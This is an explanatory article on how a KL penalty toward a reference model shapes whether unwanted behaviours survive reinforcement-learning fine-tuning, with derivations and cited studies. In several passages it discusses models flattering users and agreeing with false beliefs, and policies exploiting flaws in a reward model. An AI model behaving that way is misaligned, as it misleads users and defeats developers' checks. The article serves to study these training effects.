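# How a KL penalty toward a reference model affects whether unwanted behaviour persists

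## The KL penalty, the reference model and what it means for a behaviour to persist

A KL penalty is a term in the objective used to train a language model with reinforcement learning. It grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the reference model, an earlier model whose weights usually stay frozen. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the penalty as part of most implementations of that method. The penalty holds the model close to what the reference model does badly as well as what it does well, so it can work against a developer who is using reinforcement learning to remove an unwanted behaviour.

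### From tokens to a trained model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on everything before it. For example, a response whose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. Programs add the logarithms of these probabilities instead of multiplying, so a penalty built from log-probabilities splits into one term per token.

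A model usually produces a behaviour in some fraction of its samples, rather than always or never, and training changes that fraction.

Training runs in stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The result is a base model, which mostly just continues text. When Lambert gives Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model adds George W. Bush's name, then continues with fragments about other politicians, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate selected example responses, which teaches it the question-and-answer format. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, a scorer rates them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scorer may be a reward model, which is a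 network trained on human comparisons of responses, or a program that checks whether the final answer is correct. RL with the second kind of scorer is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

The policy is the model being trained. Its reference model is usually the SFT model, a frozen copy of the policy from the start of training.

### The objective

RL with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

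J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is a response that the policy samples for that prompt, and r(x, y) is the reward for the response. E stands for the average over prompts and responses, and π_ref is the reference model. The penalty strength β is a number from zero upwards that sets the exchange rate between reward and departure from the reference. For a single prompt the KL term is a sum over all possible responses:

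KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The objective J averages this over prompts. Several works restate J as a single distance. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), for example, shows that maximising J amounts to minimising the KL divergence from the policy to a copy of the reference re-weighted by reward.

Suppose every response to some prompt is either honest or flattering, and the developers want to remove the flattery. The reference model flatters 20% of the time. Partway through training, the policy flatters 5% of the time and has changed in no other way. The KL is then 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.20) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.80), which is −0.069 + 0.163, or 0.094 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). At β = 0.1, the penalty reduces the policy's reward by 0.0094 units. The *persistence* of an unwanted behaviour is the share of the reference model's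 rate that remains after training, which here is 5/20, or 25%.

The KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. J averages over the policy's responses, which gives the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref). Averaging over the reference model's responses gives the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is 0.140 nats in the example. If the policy stops flattering completely, the reverse KL rises only to 0.223 nats, because responses the policy never produces add nothing to an average over its responses. The forward KL becomes infinite, because the reference model still flatters and the policy now gives flattery zero probability.

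The usual penalty therefore remains finite when training removes a behaviour, as long as the reference model sometimes does something else. This also holds for behaviour worth keeping. *ARMOR* (2026) points out that reverse KL does not penalise a policy for abandoning valid parts of the reference distribution, so a policy can collapse onto a few shortcuts with little penalty if the reference model already contained them.

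### How PPO, GRPO and DPO use the reference model

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples responses, uses a second network to estimate how much better than expected each token turned out, and limits how much any one update can gain from changing the token probabilities. That limit compares the policy with a recent version of itself rather than with the reference model, so it is separate from the KL penalty. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, applies the KL penalty by subtracting it from the reward at every token, which penalises the policy for departing from the SFT model.

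*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does not use a value network. Instead, it samples a group of responses to the same prompt and scores each relative to the others. GRPO adds the KL term directly to the loss rather than the reward, which keeps it out of the group comparison. The code has to estimate this term from sampled tokens, and the choice of estimator matters.

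Direct preference optimisation (DPO) samples nothing during training and has no separate reward model. It works on pairs, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l to the same prompt, and minimises

−ln σ( β ln[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β ln[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the policy raises the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) traces the derivation from the same KL-regularised objective. DPO thus has no detachable penalty term. The reference model sits inside the loss, and β comes with it.

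### Why developers introduced the penalty

The technique is older than large language models. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) used a reward to teach rules of music theory to a small network that had learned melodies from 30,000 songs, while trying to preserve what it had learned. It tested three ways of keeping the trained network close to a frozen copy of the original, two of them derived from a KL penalty. A comparison model trained on the reward alone chose notes to which the frozen copy gave an average probability of about 0.026, roughly what random choice among the 38 actions would give. All three methods kept the network closer to the frozen copy than that. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to chatbots with a 20,000-word vocabulary. It split the penalty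 into two parts, one that favours words to which the pretrained model gives high probability and one that favours variety.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the KL penalty to GPT-2 with a reward model trained on human choices. The paper used the penalty partly to keep the output varied, and partly to keep the policy in the range where the reward model's scores are meaningful, since the reward model had learned from text the original model wrote. In the story-continuation tasks, the labellers judged only style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and relevant. Samples from a run without the penalty include "Love this ride instantly tightly", which a sentiment classifier would presumably score highly.

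That sample shows two problems. The first is a flawed reward. If a model is optimised hard enough against any learned score, the score keeps rising while quality falls. The InstructGPT paper gives this over-optimisation of the reward model as its reason for the penalty. The second is language drift, in which a model stops using ordinary language because the reward does not require it. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) found drift in a translation game when agents were trained on communication success without constraints. Adding a language model's log-likelihood to the reward somewhat improved the form of the language, but words still stopped matching their meanings.

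Drift is a current concern for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Sullivan and Koller (2026) proved in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that a reward for correct final answers alone sets no limit on how far a model's language can move from human language, whereas SFT does. They also ran experiments on grade-school maths with three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Two models' reasoning was harder for other models to follow after RL than after SFT. The third model, which could already solve much of the task, showed almost no difference.

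They also proved that any cap on drift caps the attainable reward, but their measure of drift makes this result weaker than it sounds. They use forward KL from human text, which goes to infinity as a model stops giving the wrong answers people sometimes give. Perfect accuracy therefore counts as unlimited drift, even if the reasoning stays readable. They have not yet tested the result in training.

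The remaining reason to use a KL penalty is to limit forgetting. Training on a narrow task can damage abilities that the task does not exercise, and Lambert reports work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the damage closely tracked the KL divergence between the initial and trained models (R² = 0.96). It is hard to say how much an explicit penalty adds, because the same work found that RL tends to stay near its starting point anyway, as the model trains on its own samples. A penalty was apparently not enough for InstructGPT, since Lambert notes that OpenAI also mixed pretraining text into the RL stage to repair losses on standard language benchmarks.

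### One term, three effects

All these motives depend on the reference model being worth staying close to. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) makes this assumption explicit by interpreting KL-penalised RL as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior (the belief held before the evidence) and the reward as the evidence. But training is also supposed to remove the reference model's flaws, and using that model as the prior passes its flaws on to the trained model along with its knowledge.

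The KL penalty applies to any departure from the reference model, whether or not it is an improvement. In the flattery example, cutting the rate from 20% to 5% gives a KL divergence of 0.094 nats, and so does raising it to about 39%. Whether the penalty helps or harms depends on which behaviour it preserves, and there are three cases to distinguish.

A KL penalty can prevent new unwanted behaviour, the kind the reference model almost never shows. Reward hacking, which means getting high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task, is often behaviour of this kind. The limit of this protection is easy to calculate. If the reference model produces some kind of response with probability p, a policy that produces nothing else has a KL divergence of at least −ln p nats from the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues allowed their sentiment model a divergence of 10 nats,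 which is enough to turn a kind of response that the reference model gives once in 22,000 tries into the only kind the policy gives.

The penalty can also preserve unwanted behaviour that the reference model already had, and persistence measures this. *Sequence Tutor* provides an early and fairly encouraging case. The original network repeated notes excessively, with 63.3% of its notes belonging to such runs. After RL the figure was 0.03% or less in all three variants, despite the tie to the frozen copy. But the reward for each excessive repetition was −100. A rule worth only 3 points, on having a single highest and a single lowest note, showed no consistent gain. The result depends on the reward gap, which is how much more reward a good response gets than an unwanted one. If the reward does not register a behaviour, the gap is zero and nothing counteracts the penalty's pull towards the reference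 model.

Even the repeated notes did not vanish entirely. One variant, which computed its output by multiplying the frozen copy's probabilities into its own, still produced strings of the same note, though the count of excessive repetition did not include them. Jaques and colleagues attributed these strings to the frozen copy's strong tendency to repeat notes.

The KL penalty can also preserve or limit a model's capability, and an accident at OpenAI shows that a model can stay capable while behaving very badly. Ziegler and colleagues describe a coding error that flipped the sign of the reward. The error also affected the KL term, so training still pulled the model towards natural language. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only that, whatever the prompt. The pull towards the reference model kept the text fluent but did not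 stop the model from learning this behaviour.

### What a developer can change

The most obvious setting is the penalty's strength, β. Ziegler and colleagues fixed β at 0.1 for one summarisation task and 0.03 for another. For the style tasks, they instead chose a target KL of 6 or 10 nats and used a controller that raised β when the KL was above the target and lowered it when the KL was below. A developer can also set β to zero. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, names GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among recent models trained without the penalty. The policy still starts from the same weights, so an old behaviour can survive even without the penalty.

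The reference model is the SFT model by default, but it can also be an earlier RL checkpoint, and Jaques and colleagues built one by averaging the predictions of several dialogue models. If the reference model never had the unwanted behaviour, the penalty would not pull the policy towards it.

Finally, the reference model can change during training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes runs of thousands of steps, over which the policy can move far from where it began, and the team periodically replaced the reference model with the latest policy. This reference reset returns the KL to zero and makes the policy's current behaviour the new baseline. If flattery has fallen from 20% to 5% by then, the next stretch of training holds it near 5%. If the policy has learned to game the reward, the penalty also discourages it from moving away from that behaviour.

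## Theory: how much unwanted behaviour remains at the optimum

The objective J has a single best policy, which can be written as a short formula. From this formula, we can predict how much of an unwanted behaviour would remain if training worked perfectly, given how often the reference model shows the behaviour, how much reward the behaviour loses, and β.

### The best policy for a given penalty

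For a single prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) ]

Since r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · ln[ π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) ]

This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and a re-weighted reference model, except that the re-weighted probabilities do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, Z, fixes that:

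J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*), where π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Training cannot change β ln Z. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so π\* is the best policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) proposes a Bayesian reading of KL-penalised RL based on the formula for π\*, in which exp(r/β) is the weight of the evidence.

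Z is awkward to calculate because it sums over every possible response, but it cancels when one compares two responses. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, build their analysis on this ratio:

π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β)

Now suppose that every good response earns Δ more than every unwanted one. Adding up the responses of each kind gives a rule for the behaviour as a whole:

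odds of the unwanted behaviour after training = odds in the reference model × exp(−Δ/β)

The odds are the probability that the behaviour occurs divided by the probability that it does not. A reference model that flatters in 20% of its responses has odds of 0.25. With Δ = 1 and β = 0.1, the multiplier is exp(−10), so about 0.001% of the policy's responses are still flattering. If β is 1 instead, the multiplier is exp(−1), or about 0.37, and 8.4% of responses are flattering, a persistence of 42%.

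Only the ratio of Δ to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that, for any β above zero, every response the reference model can give keeps some probability. The paper presents this as protection against a policy collapsing onto a few outputs, but the result also applies to outputs that developers want to remove. A remaining rate of 0.001% may not matter much, unless the behaviour does serious harm even when very rare.

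### Behaviour that the reward does not register

If flattering and honest responses earn the same reward, Δ is zero, the multiplier is 1 and flattery stays at 20%. Weakening the penalty does not reduce it, because the multiplier is 1 at every β above zero.

A more realistic case is a reward that penalises only some of the behaviour. Suppose 80% of the reference model's responses are honest, 10% flatter blatantly and 10% flatter so subtly that the reward model scores them as honest. With Δ = 1 and β = 0.1, training removes nearly all the blatant flattery. Its probability goes to the other two kinds in proportion to their original shares, so subtle flattery rises from 10% to 10/90, or about 11%, even though total flattery almost halves.

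*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyses a reward that is 1 when a response passes a check and 0 when it fails. As β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the "filtered model", which is equivalent to sampling from the reference model and discarding every response that fails. Responses that pass keep the same odds relative to one another as in the reference model. Lowering β further therefore applies the same filter more strictly but does not remove unwanted behaviour that passes the check.

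GX-Chen and colleagues tested the equal-reward case on a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B. They asked it for a random integer, 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. According to the formula, the two answers should keep the odds they had in the base model. But across a range of β, all but one of the ordinary KL-penalised runs ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured.

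The reference model's preference thus grew stronger. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) offers an explanation. During training, the update to each outcome is proportional to its current probability, so the more common of two equally rewarded outcomes gets the larger push. The KL penalty opposes this drift but stops it only if it is strong enough. If the same happens with undetected flaws, a flaw found in most of the passing responses could become more common than the formula predicts, and a rare one could become rarer.

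GX-Chen and colleagues propose a correction that raises the reward of good responses the reference model rarely gives, by just enough to cancel the reference model's preference. In many of the corrected runs on the integer task, the model learned to give both answers about equally often. The correction would not remove an undetected flaw, because it gives the same probability to each response above a reward threshold, including flawed responses that wrongly receive a high reward.

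### Rewards that favour the unwanted behaviour

Δ can also be negative. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They took questions from standard benchmarks, added a mistaken view from the user, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored the responses with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. For those prompts, the best policy is more sycophantic than the reference model, and a tighter penalty would limit the increase.

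To test this, researchers sampled several responses per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As they sampled more responses, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This supports the predicted direction of the effect but does not test its size under a KL penalty, because this selection method does not use one.

Their analysis also covers rewards that vary within each kind of response. The multiplier exp(−Δ/β) then becomes the average of exp(r/β) over the unwanted responses divided by the same average over the good ones. When β is small, a few very high scores can dominate these averages. For example, if honest responses earn 0 and flattering ones earn −1, one flattering response in 1,000 might exploit a flaw in the reward model and earn +1 instead. The reference model flatters 20% of the time, as before. At β = 1, flattery falls to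 8.5%, almost the same as without the flaw. At β = 0.1, it rises to 85%, and almost all the flattering responses exploit the flaw. The reference model's honest responses still earn more on average than its flattering ones, so a developer who compared only those averages would miss the problem.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that amplification effectively disappears when the reference model almost never shows the behaviour, but this holds only under a fairly tight penalty. For example, a behaviour that has a reference rate of 0.01% and earns one unit more reward than the alternatives reaches 0.03% at β = 1 and 69% at β = 0.1.

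They also derive a correction that deducts just enough from the reward for agreeing responses to stop training from increasing sycophancy. Where the uncorrected reward would increase sycophancy, the corrected reward keeps the rate exactly at the reference model's, so persistence is 100%. Getting below that rate requires a larger deduction and a detector that reliably recognises agreement with a false belief.

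### The cost of removing a common behaviour

In the flattery example, removing the behaviour completely costs 0.22 nats. For the general formula, let p be the reference model's rate, and suppose the policy drops every unwanted response while keeping the others in their old proportions. The probability of each remaining response then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − p). The logarithm of that factor is the same for every response the policy gives, so it is also the average:

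KL cost of complete removal = −ln(1 − p)

Dymetman proves that no policy can remove the behaviour completely with a smaller KL divergence from the reference model. If the reference model shows the behaviour 99% of the time, the required divergence is 4.6 nats. That is about 21 times the divergence required at 20%, although there is only about five times as much behaviour to remove. Removing a dominant behaviour requires so much more divergence because training has to build almost the whole policy out of responses that the reference model rarely gives, whereas a reference model that shows the behaviour in a minority of responses already gives plenty of good ones.

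The odds rule shows the same difference in the rates that remain. With Δ = 1, they are:

| β | Rate after training, from 20% | Rate after training, from 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 93% |
| 0.2 | 0.17% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0.001% | 0.45% |

At β = 0.5, training removes most of the minority flaw but barely reduces the dominant one. GX-Chen and colleagues give a formula for the β at which two responses become equally likely, and it also applies to two kinds of response. A flaw with a reference rate of 99% falls to 50% when β equals Δ/ln 99, or about 0.22 here. They tested the formula on an artificial problem with 100 possible outputs. It predicted that the best policy would switch from a common output with reward 0.75 to a rarer one with reward 1 at a β of about 0.13, and the switch occurred between 0.15 and 0.10.

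A β that works for one model may therefore do little for another. Dymetman calculates the β at which 90% of responses pass a check. It is about 0.23 if the base model passes 10% of the time and about 0.45 if it passes half the time. Dymetman argues that developers should choose a target pass rate and calculate β from it, which requires estimating the base model's pass rate.

The same problem arises within a single model, because the formula applies to each prompt separately. An average flattery rate of 20% could mean 20% on every prompt, or 99% on a fifth of the prompts, perhaps those where users share their own writing, and close to zero on the rest. With Δ = 1 and β = 0.2, the rate falls to 0.17% in the first case, but in the second it is still 40% on that fifth of the prompts, or 8% overall. The average rate before training is therefore a poor guide to how much flattery will remain.

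Removing the last part of a behaviour also adds a disproportionate amount of KL divergence. Reducing the behaviour's rate from 20% to 1% adds 0.18 nats, and reducing it from 1% to zero adds another 0.04, so the last twentieth of the behaviour accounts for almost a fifth of the total. As the rate approaches zero, the KL divergence added per unit of reduction grows without limit while the reward gained per unit stays constant, so the best policy always keeps some of the behaviour.

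### Reference bias under a perfect reward model

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the reference model's bias remains even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly.

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning human comparisons into rewards, sets the odds that people prefer response A to response B equal to exp(r(A) − r(B)). Suppose people prefer A 60:40. The odds are then 1.5, and the reward gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If the reference model prefers B 80:20, its odds of giving A are 0.25. At β = 1, the trained policy's odds of giving A are 1.5 × 0.25, or 0.375. It gives A about 27% of the time, up from 20%, so it still usually gives B, the response people like less.

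Xiao and colleagues want the policy to match the human split, so they would also count the 94% for A that β = 0.1 produces as a bias. Setting β to 0.23 gives the 60% they want, but only for this prompt, because the right value depends on the reference model's odds.

A developer who wants B gone would be happy with 94%. The example should concern that developer mainly when people dislike a behaviour only mildly. If people reject B 99 times in 100, the reward gap is 4.6, and B falls from 80% to about 4% at β = 1. If they reject it 60 times in 100, B falls only to 73%. Flattery may well be closer to the second case, since people often enjoy it.

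The experiments in the paper are harder to interpret. Xiao and colleagues generated two responses to each prompt and compared the probabilities that the reference model gave them, using Llama-2-7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B. The reference model often strongly favoured one response, with relative probabilities close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They warn that this imbalance can lead to "preference collapse", in which the trained policy almost entirely ignores the minority view. But they also suspect that response length causes much of the imbalance. A long response usually has a much lower probability than a short one, because its probability is the product of more token probabilities. The relative probabilities of two particular texts are therefore weak evidence of how often a model shows a behaviour, since many different texts can show the same behaviour.

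The proposed remedy replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the best policy matches the reward model's preferences exactly. In practice this produced unnatural text, so the revised method uses the reference model to identify which responses look like normal language. This version reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. The reference model therefore still influences the result, but less than it does under the KL penalty.

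### Whether another divergence would help

Xiao and colleagues also claim that replacing KL with another divergence does not cure the bias. Their claim covers f-divergences, a family that includes both directions of KL. For such a penalty, the best policy has the form

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · g((r(y) − c) / β)

where the function g depends on the divergence and the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. The paper's own version leaves out c, which affects the numbers but not the main argument. The reference probability still multiplies everything. Two responses with equal reward get the same value of g, so they keep their reference odds whichever divergence the developer picks. For behaviour that the reward does not register, the claim is correct.

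It also holds in the 60:40 example. Under the formula GX-Chen and colleagues derive for a forward KL penalty, the policy picks A 28% of the time at β = 1, compared with 27% for reverse KL. The chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative change in each probability over the reference model's responses, gives 23%.

Other divergences distort preferences even when the reference model is neutral between A and B, which is why the paper calls them worse. But the distortion can be tiny. For example, forward KL gives A 59.8% of the time instead of 60%.

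The choice of divergence matters more for behaviour that lowers the reward. A chi-squared penalty can remove such behaviour completely, which reverse KL never does. In the original example, with flattery at 20% and Δ = 1, a chi-squared penalty eliminates flattery at any β of 0.4 or below. But if unwanted behaviour does not lower the reward, no divergence in this family can make up for that.

### How GRPO changes the reward gap

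GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses, so it does not use the raw reward gap. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses the case where rewards are 0 or 1. In each round of training, the best policy is still the reference model multiplied by an exponential, but the gap of 1 between a pass and a fail becomes 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the previous policy's rewards. If that policy passes with probability s, then σ = √(s(1 − s)), apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. Since σ is at most 0.5, the gap is practically always at least 2, and it grows as passes become very common or very rare.

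Suppose a checker gives every honest response a reward of 1 and every flattering response a reward of 0. The reference model flatters 20% of the time, and β = 1. In the first round, dividing the rewards by their standard deviation widens the gap between honest and flattering responses from 1 to 2.5, which cuts flattery to 2.0%. Rewards then vary less, so the gap rises to 7.1 in the second round and flattery falls to 0.02%. Without the division, flattery would fall to 8.4% and stay there.

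The effect on a dominant flaw is even larger. If the reference model flatters 99% of the time, the first gap is about 10, and one round reduces flattery to 0.4%. A dominant flaw is harder to remove under a fixed reward gap, but in this idealised setting GRPO eliminates most of that extra difficulty.

This result has two limits. A real group contains perhaps a few dozen responses, and if all of them flatter, they all get the same reward and the policy learns nothing. The example also assumes that the reward depends only on flattery. If the reward depends mainly on whether an answer is correct, σ mostly reflects differences in correctness, and a small deduction for flattery stays small after dividing by σ. Flattery that the checker cannot detect still has a gap of zero after the division.

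### What the formula assumes

The derivation assumes that the policy can represent any distribution, but a real network cannot. Dymetman shows how much this can matter in a toy model that writes three-symbol sequences. A sequence passes if its first and last symbols match, but the policy chooses the last symbol without access to the first. It therefore cannot reproduce the filtered model, which spreads its probability over nine passing sequences. The best policy found in training put 97% of its probability on three sequences at β = 0.2, and on one sequence at β = 0.1.

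A language model is far more flexible than this toy model, but Dymetman cites proofs that some simple checks produce filtered models that standard language models cannot represent. When that happens, responses with equal reward need not keep their reference odds. An undetected flaw could then disappear or become dominant, depending on whether the policy happens to settle on clean or flawed responses, and the odds rule cannot be used to predict which.

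The formula also requires the penalty to be the exact reverse KL, but training code uses an estimate. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, found that GRPO's penalty behaves essentially like forward KL once training has settled. The resulting policy is still the reference probabilities multiplied by a factor that grows with reward, but that factor is no longer exponential, so the rates calculated above don't apply.

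Finally, training may not reach the optimum even when the policy can represent it. Dymetman repeated the toy experiment with a policy flexible enough to reproduce the filtered model. When β was small, training from the reference model still collapsed, but the collapse was much less severe when training started from a solution for a moderate β.

The size of the predicted effects is another reason to doubt that real runs reach the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, a reward gap of only 0.1 should divide the odds of a behaviour by more than 10⁴³, making it unobservable. If developers can still measure the behaviour after such a run, either the behaviour does not consistently lower the reward or training stopped far from the optimum.

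## Why training can stall before it reaches that optimum

Real runs can fall well short of what the odds rule predicts, partly because the reward affects the policy only through the responses that the policy samples. If none of the samples for a prompt is honest, the reward cannot directly make honesty more likely on that prompt. The KL penalty can still act on every update once the policy differs from the reference model, whether or not any sample is honest.

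### Groups in which every response earns the same reward

GRPO makes the sampling problem easy to calculate. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, study it in safety training, which aims to stop a model from complying with harmful requests. Suppose a safe response earns 1, an unsafe one earns 0, and the policy responds safely to a given prompt with probability p. GRPO scores each response against its group's average, so a group of G responses teaches the policy something about safety only if it contains both kinds. The probability of such a mixed group is

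P(mixed) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

The two subtracted terms are the chances that all the responses are safe and that all are unsafe. With groups of eight, 99% of groups are mixed, containing both safe and unsafe responses, when the chance p of a safe response is 50%. This falls to 34% when p is 5% and 8% when p is 1%. Likewise, if an unwanted behaviour is rare and only 1% of responses are unsafe, 8% of groups are mixed. In a preliminary run with rewards of this kind, Chen and colleagues found that half the groups of eight were entirely unsafe.

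A safe response gets a higher normalised score when it is rarer in its group. A single safe response among eight scores √7, or about 2.6, while each safe response in an evenly split group scores 1. Learning therefore continues when safe responses are rare, but it depends on the few that happen to be sampled.

A reward with finer grades avoids exact ties, but Chen and colleagues point out that if all eight responses are unsafe, GRPO still reinforces the ones that score above the group's average.

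### What the KL penalty does when rewards tie

When all the rewards in a group are equal, the reward part of GRPO's loss has zero gradient and only the separate KL term remains, as *ExTra* (2026) proves. Some training recipes also include an entropy bonus, which pays the policy for spreading its probability over many responses. The second theorem in Chen and colleagues' paper describes where these two terms would take the policy if every response within reach were unsafe and earned the same reward:

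π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^α, where α = λ_KL / (λ_KL + λ_H)

Here λ_KL is the penalty strength, called β above, and λ_H is the weight of the entropy bonus. The formula follows from collecting the ln π terms from the penalty and the bonus and setting the derivative to zero, which gives ln π = α ln π_ref + constant.

If the two weights are equal, α is 0.5, and two unsafe responses that the reference model gives in a 4:1 ratio end up at 2:1. This fits what Chen and colleagues saw on difficult prompts, where unsafe responses stayed common and became more varied in meaning. Without an entropy bonus, α is 1 and the policy settles at the reference model.

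The theorem leaves safe responses out of the calculation, so it describes how probability is distributed among unsafe responses but does not prove that their total probability stays high.

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so the KL term has no gradient and an all-unsafe group for a prompt changes nothing. Because all prompts share the same weights, later training on other prompts may make the policy slightly safer on this prompt too. Another all-unsafe group would then leave the policy unchanged if β were zero, but with a KL penalty it pulls the policy back towards its old behaviour.

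*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested which term dominates in such cases. The test used 190 maths problems that a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. During GRPO training on these problems, the reward signal vanished and the KL term dominated the updates, although the paper's default β was only 0.001. The test does not measure how much learning from other problems the KL term would undo.

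The result also depends on where the code applies the penalty. *ARES* (2025) points out that a penalty inside the reward affects how responses in a group are compared. Responses with equal task rewards no longer tie, because those whose probability has risen least relative to the reference model score highest. If the code also divides by the group's standard deviation, it scales these differences up to the size of ordinary reward differences, however small β is. Training on that group then moves the policy back toward the reference model.

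### Why learning slows at very high and very low rates

Larger groups would produce fewer ties, but training would still be slow for behaviours that are nearly universal or nearly absent. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, give the reason in a study of models that can either answer a question or abstain. Their result applies to any choice between two kinds of response. Let p be the probability of the better kind, v the logarithm of its odds, v_ref the same quantity for the reference model, and Δ the reward gap. Following the exact gradient, training changes v at a rate proportional to

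p(1 − p) · [Δ − β(v − v_ref)]

The bracket reaches zero when v = v_ref + Δ/β, which is the odds rule again. The factor p(1 − p) multiplies both the reward and the penalty, so it affects the speed of training but not the optimum. It is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. Training therefore starts to shift a flaw with a 99% rate about 25 times more slowly than one with a 50% rate.

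Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a more general result for the KL-penalised objective. If rewards vary little among the starting model's responses, learning is slow even when the reward model ranks every response correctly and the gradients are exact. Their lower bound on learning time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance, so it rises only about threefold when the variance is 25 times smaller.

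GRPO recovers some of the lost speed by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses training without the KL penalty and finds that the share of bad responses, p, falls at a speed proportional to [p(1 − p)]^1.5. Without the division, the exponent would be 2. In both cases, the speed approaches zero when nearly all or almost none of the responses are bad.

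With a strong KL penalty, GRPO can also stop early. In the previous section's example, one round of GRPO at β = 1 cut flattery from 99% to 0.4%. That calculation held the standard deviation fixed while the policy optimised, but GRPO code normally recalculates it for each group. The effective reward gap then shrinks from 10 to below 3 as honest responses become more common. By Che and colleagues' formula, the KL penalty balances this gap when about 15% of responses are honest, so flattery stops falling at about 85%. At β = 0.1 the penalty is too weak to stop training early, and flattery falls almost to zero.

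A model can also lose good behaviour because this pull fades. Che and colleagues examine a reward that gives 1 for a correct answer, a penalty for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If answering loses points on average, a model can drift into abstaining on everything, including questions it can solve. As answering becomes rare, the KL penalty's pull towards answering fades. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this happened within ten training steps, and the gradients from the reward and the KL penalty both measured zero on questions the model could still solve.

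The penalty does little to prevent such a collapse. A model that starts out answering 88% of the time on every prompt can stop answering altogether with a KL divergence of 2.1 nats. Che and colleagues give 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range for β, so the penalty would reduce the reward by at most about 0.11.

### GRPO on harmful requests

Chen and colleagues trained four reasoning models for 4,500 steps with groups of eight responses. They weighted the KL penalty and the entropy bonus at 1.0 each, which makes α = 0.5 in their theorem. *ARMOR* describes a KL weight of β = 1.0 as extreme because it suppresses useful exploration along with harmful changes.

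Their main measure, the average safety error, combines the rates of harmful responses on three benchmarks with the rate at which the model refuses harmless prompts. Plain GRPO raised this error from 22.6% to 24.9% on Qwen3-4B and lowered it from 39.1% to 16.1% on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B. The table shows the two kinds of error separately.

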